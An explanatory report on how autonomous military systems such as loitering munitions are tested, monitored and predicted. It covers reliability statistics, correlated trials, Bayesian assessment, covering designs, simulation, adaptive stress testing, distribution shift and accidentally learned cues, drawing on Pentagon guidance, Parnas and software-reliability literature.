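# Assessing, monitoring and predicting the behaviour of autonomous military systems

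## What is the problem, and how long has it been recognised?

An autonomous military system is a machine that an armed force gives a task and that then chooses its own actions without continuous human control. Some drones, ground vehicles, undersea vehicles and air-defence guns work this way for all or part of a mission. Before using one, an armed force needs some idea of what it will do. Testing provides this for most equipment, but it works less well for autonomous systems because their behaviour depends on what they encounter, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance. Software engineers were writing about a version of this problem in the 1980s, and the US military has studied it repeatedly since 2010.

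### What a commander knows before launch

A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone. It flies over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. According to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, some models already in service can hunt for enemy radars on their own by matching radio signals against a stored signature. A hypothetical newer model instead uses a camera and a neural network trained on labelled pictures to pick out armoured vehicles. A commander gives this munition a search area, a time limit and a type of target, then launches it.

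At launch, the commander knows the boundaries of the area, the munition's flight time, the size of its warhead and its test results, and may know from reconnaissance where enemy vehicles were an hour earlier. The commander does not know which vehicle the munition will strike, when it will strike, or who will be beside the vehicle. The ICRC regards this gap in knowledge as common to all autonomous weapons, however simple, because the surroundings trigger the attack at a time and place the user did not choose.

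The neural network adds a separate gap in knowledge. Its engineers did not specify what a tank looks like. Training produced a set of numbers that sorts their pictures correctly, but the sorting may depend on features they did not intend. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle whose vision component triggers a stop at a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. Such a component will pass any test in which the only red objects are stop signs. Better reconnaissance reduces the commander's ignorance of the search area but not ignorance of the network, which requires better testing.

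### Autonomy, learning and testing

Testers have reason to distinguish autonomy from artificial intelligence. A machine is autonomous when someone hands it a task and it carries on without outside control. Artificial intelligence is a family of techniques for doing work that normally needs human intelligence, and it is one way to build an autonomous system. In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A part of a system built this way is called a learned component. Many autonomous systems have no learned components. The ICRC surveyed autonomous weapons in 2019 and found that they generally ran on simple, rule-based software.

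Official bodies have differed on how broadly to define autonomy. The definition in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, was broad. As repeated to industry by the Autonomy COI (2015), a Pentagon group that coordinates research, it covers any action that is automatic or "self-governing" within specified boundaries. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), a research plan for the testing of autonomy, reserved the word for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. Under that stricter definition, autonomous systems are inherently hard to predict, since a system whose designers had foreseen every situation would count only as automation.

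The reference text for weapons in the United States is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The same loitering munition could be either, with no change to its hardware. It is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out a particular tank before launch, and autonomous if the operator only gives it an area to search.

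Verification checks a system against its written specification. Validation checks whether it does what its users need, in conditions as realistic as testers can arrange. A target recogniser might pass verification by finding the required share of tanks in a set of pictures, then fail validation because it performs poorly at dusk, when the brigade that receives it mostly fights. Verification requires a usable specification, and autonomous behaviour is hard to specify. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool. The requirement "the arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool", and a list of objects to avoid will omit any new objects that later appear in the workspace.

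Testing traditionally runs in stages. The manufacturer tests first. Government engineers then do developmental testing while the design can still change. Next comes operational testing, in which other testers try the finished system in conditions that imitate real use. More tests may follow after the armed force accepts the system. The Pentagon now wants these stages to overlap, because software updates may arrive weekly or even daily.

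Testing maps a system's operating envelope, the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work and have evidence that it does. Weather, terrain, clutter, enemy action and friendly forces each add dimensions to the envelope. The combinations can run to billions or trillions, so testers can only try a sample of them.

### Reliability and predictability

Reliability measures how often a system fails under stated conditions, while predictability measures how well people can tell in advance what it will do in a particular situation. The ICRC illustrates the difference with an anti-personnel landmine. A good mine is highly reliable because it detonates every time something heavy enough presses on it. It is also predictable in what the ICRC calls the narrow sense, because its mechanism is perfectly understood. But it is extremely unpredictable in the broad sense, which concerns the outcome,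 because the person who lays it cannot know who will step on it or when. Conversely, a shell with a bad fuze aimed at a known bunker is unreliable because it often fails to work, but its effect when it does work is easy to predict.

Some invented figures show how the two come apart for the loitering munition. Suppose it strikes a correct target in 99% of trials over open desert and in 60% of trials over villages, and that nine trials in ten took place over desert. The overall success rate is

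0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951,

or about 95%. As a statement of reliability for that mix of conditions, the figure is perfectly honest. As a forecast for tomorrow's mission over a village it is badly wrong, because the relevant figure is 60%. Even the 60% leaves open whether tomorrow's flight will be one of the failures, and what the munition will hit if it is.

### Assessing, forecasting and monitoring

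Assessment before use examines how a type of system performs over a range of conditions. Testers try to establish where it performs well, where it performs badly, and where its performance is unknown, and the Department of Defense asks for all three.

Forecasting how a system will behave on a mission differs from assessing it, and is more the commander's task than the tester's. The commander has to combine the test results with a description of the search area. If the description is wrong, the forecast can fail even though the assessment was sound. If the area lies outside the operating envelope, no assessment covers it. The ICRC likewise says that people supervising a machine as it works need to know about the future environment as well as the machine to judge when they will need to step in.

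Monitoring tracks what the system actually does. During a mission, it can give someone the chance to intervene. Over months of use, it can show that the assessment is out of date. US Directive 3000.09 requires the military service that owns a weapon to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

Evidence gathered for one of these purposes may be of little use for another. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) discussed this problem in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. They separated the explanations an engineer needs to diagnose a fault from those that let someone predict behaviour or find the limits of dependable performance. If an investigation after a crash finds that a long shadow caused the network's error, an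 engineer can use this to retrain the network, but a commander cannot use it to predict which other shadows will cause the same error.

### Fixed rules, frozen training and continued learning

If a ship's defensive gun fires when a radar track meets stored limits for speed, height and heading, an engineer can work out from those rules what it will do for any track, but not which tracks will appear on the day. As the ICRC points out, air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could stop them, so knowing the rules does not guarantee that the outcome can be foreseen.

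The loitering munition's recogniser has no readable rules, but its makers can freeze it so that it stops learning when training ends. Testers can then combine results from repeated trials of the same software, and the statistics stay meaningful as long as the software and the conditions don't change. In practice, both soon do. Directive 3000.09 itself requires tests to confirm that a force can rapidly reprogram such algorithms on new input data. Retraining produces a somewhat different component, and the directive requires testers to check that its critical safety features have not got worse.

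A system that keeps learning in the field can change after it has been tested, so test results describe it only as it was at the time. The Pentagon calls this kind of learning "dynamic learning" and says it is not yet widespread. Its example is a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible and may or may not be sensible, but it will affect how the vehicle behaves on any other brown ground. Such a system's performance can also drift, and long stretches of routine work can erase what it learned about rare but important situations. Haugh and colleagues concluded that testers would need to predict the system "as it might become", which traditional testing never included.

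The Department of Defense gives weight to the opposing argument that refusing to field learning systems also carries a military risk. A system that never adapts responds predictably to the enemy's actions, and the enemy can exploit that.

### Parnas on missile defence, 1985

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a means of making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software that would detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads, with almost no time for people to take part. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains eight essays that the computer scientist David Parnas submitted in June 1985 with his resignation from the programme's computing panel. He had worked on real-time software for military aircraft for more than eight years,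 and he stressed that he did not object to weapons work in general.

Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. An amplifier's behaviour, for example, can be described by continuous functions. A small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can infer a good deal from a few measurements about the values in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and programmers cannot be sure from testing one state that the program will work in the next. They rely on trial and error, releasing a program once the rate of new errors found has fallen to a level management will accept, and repairing the rest in use. Parnas mentioned programmers travelling by helicopter to navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of army trucks in Vietnam.

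Missile defence would have taken that remedy away, for several reasons that made each other worse:

- Designers could not know the flight characteristics of the targets and decoys before the battle, and the enemy could change some of them on the day. Fire-control software has to assume such characteristics, so Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors".
- Nobody could stage a realistic attack as a rehearsal, and no large software system had ever gone into service without extensive realistic testing.
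- The battle would end before anyone could correct the program.
- The attacker would disable parts of the network in ways nobody could foresee, while the remaining computers still had to meet strict deadlines.

He then rejected the proposed solutions. Artificial intelligence in 1985 often meant encoding experts' rules of thumb one at a time, which in his experience produced programs that were "poorly understood and hard to predict". Mathematical proof had succeeded only with small programs. Even a flawless proof would show only that a program matched its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for unknown targets.

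Some on the programme disagreed with Parnas. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reported the reply that he had been too quick to judge a concept still in development, and that the panel was there to find and try to solve such problems. The official answer was the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), in which members from industry, government and universities concluded that the battle-management software was feasible. The United States never built the full system, so events did not settle the dispute.

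Parnas's argument applies only partly to the loitering munition. Its makers can test-fly it repeatedly over a range and correct the software between missions, which greatly weakens two of his objections. His point about targets still holds, because the enemy decides what a tank will look like on the day and can cover it with branches or put a decoy beside it. His point about time also holds, at least for the last seconds of the dive.

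### The official studies, 2010 to 2025

In 2010 the US Air Force published Technology Horizons, a study of its research priorities up to 2030. In a passage that the Department of Defense later quoted, the Air Force said that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but that only fairly simple ones could be certified because engineers lacked suitable methods for verification and validation.

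Two years later, the Defense Science Board thought the armed forces were making too little use of autonomy, partly because operators did not trust unmanned systems to work as intended. It asked the Pentagon to create test techniques for the special problems of autonomy. But it also found that the autonomy already in the field had bypassed the formal test process under the pressure of recent wars. The obstacle the Air Force had identified evidently did not stop forces from fielding systems they needed urgently. The board admired the way troops had adapted these machines to uses that neither the requirements nor the engineers had foreseen. Such adaptation makes testing harder, since troops may use a system in conditions the test plan did not cover.

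By 2015 the Pentagon had a working group on the subject, with members from the service laboratories and test centres. Its strategy named four "enduring problems". There were too many possible states to search ("state-space explosion"); the environments were unpredictable; interactions between systems could produce emergent behaviour, which does not show in tests of the parts; and communication between people and machines was hard to get right. The group added six gaps in engineering practice:

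- requirements that nobody can verify
- missing standards for models and interfaces
- test ranges and skills unsuited to systems that learn
- certification that assumes a human operator will make up for brittle software
- no checking of behaviour during operations
- evidence that one programme cannot reuse from another

In 2018, Haugh and colleagues reported ten recurring challenges, taken from training materials the Pentagon was then preparing. Emergent behaviour, human trust and incomplete specifications were familiar. Several others reflected the arrival of machine learning. Testers would have to examine how the software made decisions, check the data that trained it, and allow for changes in behaviour after fielding. They also observed that the most striking successes of artificial intelligence had come where mistakes had minor consequences, which is seldom true of weapons.

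The guidebook of September 2025 is the most detailed of these documents. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing wrote it as non-binding guidance, mainly for government test teams. It covers military systems that act physically in the world, but not software that only advises people. Two of the challenges it lists are overarching. Test teams have to move from separate test stages to continuous testing, and they have to test the whole cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Noise or delay at one step of this cycle can grow at the next, so a system may fail even when each component works.

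The thirteen specific challenges are requirements, test infrastructure, personnel, exploitable vulnerabilities, safety, ethics, data, teaming between people and machines, black-box components, changing missions, dynamic learning, test coverage, and integration with other systems. Participants in a 2022 workshop rated safety the most critical.

The table sets Parnas's essays beside the three most itemised official lists.

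| Difficulty | Parnas, 1985 | Department of Defense, 2015 | Haugh and colleagues, 2018 | Department of Defense, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More situations than anyone can test | Yes | Yes | In passing | Yes |
| Behaviour that is hard to specify | Yes | Yes | In passing | Yes |
| Surprises from interacting parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on what people can supervise or correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
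| Software whose decisions are opaque | Rule-based programs only | No separate item | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning after fielding | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Ethics as a test problem | No | No | No | Yes |

The top four rows describe difficulties that predate modern machine learning and would remain even in systems with no learned components. The next three became prominent as armed forces adopted trained software. Ethics appears as a separate item only in 2025, where the Pentagon's complaint is that there are no established standards for testing systems against its ethical principles for artificial intelligence.

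The table is weaker evidence of forty years of agreement than it may appear, because the official lists are not independent of one another. The 2015 strategy quotes the studies of 2010 and 2012, the 2018 list comes from Pentagon training materials, and the 2025 guidebook draws on the same community of testers. A problem can also recur in the lists even when work on it has progressed. In 2010 the Air Force complained that suitable methods did not exist. The 2025 guidebook describes 29 methods and practices and matches them to the challenges they may help with. They range from simulation to runtime assurance, in which a simpler trusted program watches a complex one. However, the guidebook also describes the simulation tools needed for realistic testing as undeveloped or in their infancy.

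## How many tests would show that a system is reliable enough?

Testers can measure how reliable a weapon is by running many trials and counting the failures. A short formula gives the number of trials they need. That number is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so it is manageable for common failures, but no test programme could run enough trials for the rarest ones. This is why there is interest in choosing test conditions carefully and running most of the trials in simulation.

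### Counting failure-free trials

Suppose the loitering munition has an unknown probability p of failing on any one mission, where failing means striking something other than an armoured vehicle. It succeeds on one trial with probability 1 − p, and on n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, provided one trial has no bearing on the next. Testers want a run of successes so long that a munition with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it. They therefore set

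(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

and take logarithms of both sides to get

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 this comes to −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so they need 299 trials. When p is small, n is roughly 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Time at ten trials a day | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 days | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months | about 4,740 |
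| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years | about 47,400 |

Ten live trials a day, every day of the year, is a brisk pace for a weapon that may destroy itself each time.

The 5% in the formula gives what statisticians call 95% confidence, which means that a munition that is not good enough would pass at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a munition that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. A good munition can also easily fail the test. One that fails 1 time in 200, half the rate allowed by a 1-in-100 requirement, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures, but then they need more trials.

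### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the test conditions match the mix found in real use, that the software does not change, and that testers recognise every failure. For the munition, recognising a failure means establishing what it hit and whether that was a proper target.

Independence is easily lost. Ten flights over one range on one sunny afternoon share the same light, terrain and targets, so a recogniser that copes with the first will probably cope with the rest. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If the trials are independent, λ equals p. If λ is larger, failures cluster, with long runs of success between them, and the probability of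 n successes in a row becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))^(n − 1).

A munition that fails 1 time in 100, in clusters averaging ten failures (λ = 0.9), has a 73% chance of passing 299 trials, compared with 5% under the simple formula. If λ is 1, the chance of passing is 1 − p, however many trials there are. Salako and Zhao point out that a system failing more often than its target of 1 in 10,000 could then pass any number of tests with a probability of up to 0.9999.

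They also worked out how confident an assessor should be who sees a 5% chance of this kind of clustering. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief, confidence in the system rises with the early successes, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes eventually becomes better evidence that the tests are too easy, or that nobody is noticing the failures, than that the system is good. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assuming that tests are independent sometimes makes almost no difference and sometimes makes too much to ignore. Spreading trials over many days and sites helps, but it makes each trial slower and more expensive.

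The mix of test conditions matters just as much. If nine trials in ten take place over desert, 299 trials include only about 30 over villages. Thirty successes without a failure rule out failure rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence, so a test that supports a claim of 1 in 100 overall supports only about 1 in 10 for villages. Better statistics cannot make up for the missing village trials. War also changes the environment in which a system operates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observed that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to compare the stress that the two environments put on software.

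Strictly, every software update sets the count of failure-free trials back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how much harm the new fault might do, and that only a long period of failure-free running can show that it is absent. Restarting after each repair also gives an unreliable system more chances to pass. Suppose a munition fails 1 time in 100, and after each failed test its makers change something that has no effect and start again. If a test requires 299 trials without a failure, the munition has a 5% chance of passing any one test, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five.

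### Very rare failures

Civil aviation has long had to show very high reliability, usually quoted as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Seeing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

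Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by repairing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

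In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone with no prior knowledge of a program, who has watched it run for t hours without failing, should give it a probability of t / (t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. By this formula, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 91% chance of lasting another 100, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. They also found that, between the 40th and 130th failures in tests of a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

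These results concern failure rates far below what most weapons need, so they don't rule out measuring software reliability altogether, though they are often quoted as if they did. Littlewood and Strigini remark that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civil ones, because a simple, conservative design that would protect a crew from its own equipment may leave the crew exposed to the enemy. Testing against a requirement of 1 failure in 1,000 missions takes ten months of daily trials, which is expensive but possible, at least for one version of the software. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to demand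 the number, and a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same formula to driverless cars, using the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. The same test for injuries or crashes, which are much more common, would take only a few million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just setting an upper limit, would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

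Ten years later, the forecast has held up well. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. According to The Drive, the taxis covered about 50 million miles in the period studied. TechSpot reported that they crashed 68% less often than human drivers, although their crash rate was slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Fifty million miles were therefore plenty for comparing crash rates but are far too few for comparing death rates. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the formula would rule out only death rates above 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. The comparison also depended on Waymo's choice to publish its mileage. IIHS pointed out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that American companies must report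 crashes but not the miles they drive, which are needed to calculate a rate.

### Using prior knowledge

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine test results with the degree of belief that other evidence already justifies, which can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a cautious version of this method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

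Suppose the munition's engineers aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the assessor wants to show only that it is better than 1 in 1,000. Design reviews and earlier tests have made the assessor 90% confident that the engineers met their goal, or odds of 9 to 1. Zhao and colleagues assume the worst case for the remaining 10%, a failure rate barely over 1 in 1,000, where it is hardest to detect. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the trials must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each success multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999, so about 830 successes are enough, compared with 2,995 under the ordinary formula.

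An assessor who starts out doubtful needs more successes under this method. If the assessor is initially 10% confident that the system meets the goal, the odds have to rise from 9 to 1 against to 19 to 1 in favour, a factor of 171, which takes about 5,710 successes. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. Strong prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than people cut the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million, while weak confidence raised it to 476 million.

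The conclusion then depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple back-up system that can stop the vehicle safely and that engineers can check by established methods. A learned component offers weaker grounds, since engineers usually have no proof that its design is correct. A good record with earlier products gives only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% would therefore require eight comparable products, each shown to have met its goal.

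Doubts about an update can also add a surprising amount to the testing required. Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose old software had driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new software is no worse, no further driving is needed. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new software must drive about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it must drive 170 million. The same figures apply when the software stays the same but the car moves to another city. For an armed force that updates its software every week, that last 1% of doubt may be the hardest to remove.

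### Covering the combinations

A long run of successes supports a claim about an average, but it does not show which combinations of conditions the trials included. For an autonomous system, twenty factors, such as light, rain, road surface and type of target, with three settings each, give 3^20 or about 3.5 billion combinations. That is near the bottom of the Department of Defense's range of billions to trillions. Testing them all at one combination a second would take about 110 years.

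Designed experiments reduce the number by choosing combinations so that each trial gives information about several factors at once. Pentagon regulations require such statistical methods. Take three factors with two settings each: day or dusk, open ground or clutter, and slow or fast targets. There are eight combinations, but testers can learn a good deal from four:

| Trial | Light | Ground | Target |
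|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day | Open | Fast |
| B | Dusk | Open | Slow |
| C | Day | Cluttered | Slow |
| D | Dusk | Cluttered | Fast |

Each setting appears twice, so testers can compare the two dusk trials with the two day trials, then use the same four results to compare slow targets with fast ones. But with only four trials, if the munition fails only when dusk and clutter coincide, testers will see one bad result, in trial D, and will need further trials to find out whether the target's speed contributed. The Department of Defense recommends designing each round of tests from the results of the previous one.

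When there are too many factors to test every combination of settings, testers can use a pairwise covering set, a list of trials in which every setting of each factor appears at least once with every setting of every other factor. For example, twenty factors with three settings each have 3.5 billion possible combinations. But they form only 190 pairs of factors, and each pair has nine combinations of settings, which makes 1,710 pairings to cover. Each trial covers 190 of these, one for each pair of factors, so the minimum would be nine trials if none repeated a pairing. In practice, 20 trials are enough.

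The test set is smaller because it leaves things out. The same 20 factors have 30,780 possible combinations of three settings. Twenty trials cover at most 22,800 of these, so at least a quarter are never tested. If a failure occurs only when five particular settings coincide, only 1 in 243 of all possible trials would include that combination, and a set of 20 will most likely miss it. Testing a pair of settings once or twice also gives little evidence of how often the system fails there, since a munition that fails 10% of the time at dusk in clutter will usually succeed on a single try. A covering set also omits any factor that nobody thought to list.

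All these methods also assume that a system performs between the tested points much as it does at them, which Parnas denied for ordinary software. The problem is worse when testers cannot see how the software reaches its decisions. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that testers then cannot draw conclusions about scenarios they have not tried. It calls for them to obtain and check a model of what drives a system's decisions so that they can then measure its performance with confidence.

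### Simulation and mixed testing

Simulation makes such large numbers of tests practical. If a mission lasts twenty minutes, 29,956 simulated missions take 416 days on one computer running in real time, and about four days on a hundred. Some software can run faster than real time, though the Department of Defense cautions that decision software built to run at normal speed may behave unrealistically when testers speed it up. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they could in principle demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate in 16 days. But flight-control software and munitions that process video handle ten or more inputs a second.

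The Department of Defense recommends alternating between cheap simulations and live trials, which are more accurate but expensive. Testers first run very large batches of simple simulations, often of one component such as the target recogniser, to find the conditions where it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. More trials in those conditions would teach them little, so they run live trials in the conditions in between. If the live results disagree with the simulation, they look for the error in the simulation, correct it and repeat the batch. They then add more components and repeat the whole process.

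Tests can combine simulation and live trials in varying proportions, an approach the Pentagon calls live, virtual and constructive testing. In the live part, real people use real equipment. In the virtual part, real people operate simulated equipment, and in the constructive part the people are simulated too. A test of the loitering munition might fly a real airframe without a warhead over a range while a computer feeds its recogniser pictures of imaginary tanks. Testers can then stage encounters that would be too dangerous or too costly with real vehicles. The airframe is exposed to real wind and vibration, but the recogniser, which most needs testing, is still tested only on images the simulation can produce.

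### Searching for failures automatically

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on easy cases. Automated search uses the results so far to decide what to try next. One common approach looks for the boundary between success and failure:

1. Testers choose the conditions to vary, such as the height of the sun, the haze and the angle of the target. They also choose a score for each run, such as the recogniser's margin of preference for "tank" over "truck".
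2. They simulate a few hundred missions spread across the whole range of conditions.
3. A program fits a surrogate model to the results, a quick approximation that predicts the score at settings nobody has tried.
4. The program picks new settings where the predicted score changes steeply, or where its prediction is least certain.
5. The simulator runs those settings and the program updates the surrogate. The two steps repeat until the boundary stops moving.
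6. Testers take a few settings from each side of the boundary and try them live.

Suppose only the sun's height varies, and the recogniser succeeds with the sun 60 degrees above the horizon but fails at 10 degrees. Ten runs, each at the midpoint of the range that still contains the boundary between success and failure, would locate that boundary to within 0.05 degrees. Testing every 0.05 degrees would take about 1,000 runs. The faster method works only if there is one boundary. If there is also a narrow band of failures around 50 degrees, the search may miss it.

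Other methods search for a sequence of events that leads to a failure. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulated run, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, so it gradually finds the most likely sequences that lead to one. Researchers had already applied the method to aircraft collision-avoidance systems when *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to cars.

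A search deliberately picks unusual conditions, so the list of failures it produces does not give a failure rate. Testers can correct for this if they know how often those conditions arise. Suppose low sun glare occurs on 1 mission in 1,000, and the recogniser fails in 30 out of 100 simulated runs with glare. Glare then adds 0.001 × 0.30, or 3 failures in 10,000 missions, to the overall failure rate. Testers sampling missions at random would have needed more than 3,000 runs on average to see one such failure. The estimate depends on the figure of 1 in 1,000, which might be 1 in 20 in a desert winter, when the sun is low for much of the day.

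### Checking the simulator

Testers validate a simulator by running live tests under the same conditions and comparing the results. The Department of Defense asks them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average, and to look for patterns in the differences that might reveal a bias. If they use a surrogate model, they must check that too, since it can fit the runs it was built from and still predict new ones badly. The department also prefers simulators that the government owns, so that the developer's hopes do not influence the results.

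These comparisons work well for ordinary performance but badly for rare failures. Suppose a simulator puts the munition's failure rate at 1 in 10,000, and testers check this with 100 live trials, all of which succeed. The result fits the simulator's figure, but it would also occur 37% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 100. Testers would still need the 29,956 trials that the simulator was meant to replace to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000 by live trials alone.

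Small errors in a simulator can also cause large relative errors in its predictions of rare events. Suppose a munition's errors in range follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 metres, but the simulator uses 1 metre. For overshoots of more than 1 metre, the simulator predicts 16% and the true figure is 20%, which is close enough for many purposes. For overshoots of more than 4 metres, far enough to reach a bystander 4 metres beyond the target, it predicts about 3 in 100,000 and the true figure is about 43 in 100,000, nearly fourteen times as many. Thirty live shots would probably not expose the error, because chance alone typically shifts the measured standard deviation by about 13%.

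Porter and colleagues accept that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They propose treating these systems somewhat like junior doctors in training. The armed force would field only the least risky function, under supervision, while the system recorded what it would have done with the riskier ones. Two hundred vehicles that each recorded five such decisions a day would accumulate 29,956 within a month. Many of those decisions would share the same terrain and weather, so they would be far from independent. The vehicles would also never act on them, so nobody would see their results.

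## Why can a system that passed its tests fail in the field?

A test result shows how a system behaved under the test conditions, and someone then has to judge how far it applies elsewhere. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, draw much the same contrast as Parnas did, using a car tyre instead of the amplifier. Engineers know which road conditions affect a tyre's grip and how grip varies with them, so a few tests are enough. They often do not even know which features of the surroundings will affect autonomous software.

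### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. The loitering munition that scored 95% overall but only 60% over villages is a mild case, because testers who recorded results separately for each condition can correct the forecast by reweighting those results. If the field contains a condition they never tested, they have no result to reweight. The correct answer can also change while the images stay the same, a problem that a better camera will not fix. For example, when a militia starts carrying ammunition in ordinary white pickups, the label "civilian" becomes wrong for some of them.

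A US Air Force experiment from 2021 suggests how far performance can fall when conditions change. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental recogniser performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Major General Daniel Simpson put the accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show which of them lowered the accuracy.

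More varied training data would have helped, but armed forces find such data hard to get. A car company can photograph pedestrians from any angle, whereas an air force may have many overhead pictures of a foreign missile and hardly any from the side. The Department of Defense also says that realistic data on how an adversary would behave in a future war do not exist, and that adversaries conceal and mislead. Developers can generate artificial pictures, but someone then has to show that they resemble real ones.

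More recently, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the range at which drones in Ukraine can recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions. In combat, a crew that relied on the best range from a clear-day trial could have half the distance it expected. At 100 kilometres an hour, that would leave 36 seconds before impact instead of 72. Range is only a partial measure of robustness, since a recogniser can detect vehicles from far away and still confuse one type with another.

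### Cues learned by accident

Accidental cues, like the shade of red in the Pentagon's stop-sign example, are easy to miss when a recogniser is tested in the usual way. Developers often collect one large set of pictures, train the network on most of them and test it on the rest. Any accidental cue in the training pictures will then be just as common in the test pictures.

Suppose developers hold back 500 pictures of tanks and 500 of trucks to test a network. They photographed most of the tanks on a training ground and most of the trucks on roads, so churned earth appears in 490 of the tank pictures and 10 of the truck pictures. If the network had learned only to detect churned earth, it would label 490 tanks and 490 trucks correctly, a score of 98%. On a paved motorway it would label every vehicle a truck, and an engineer reading its code would find no mistake.

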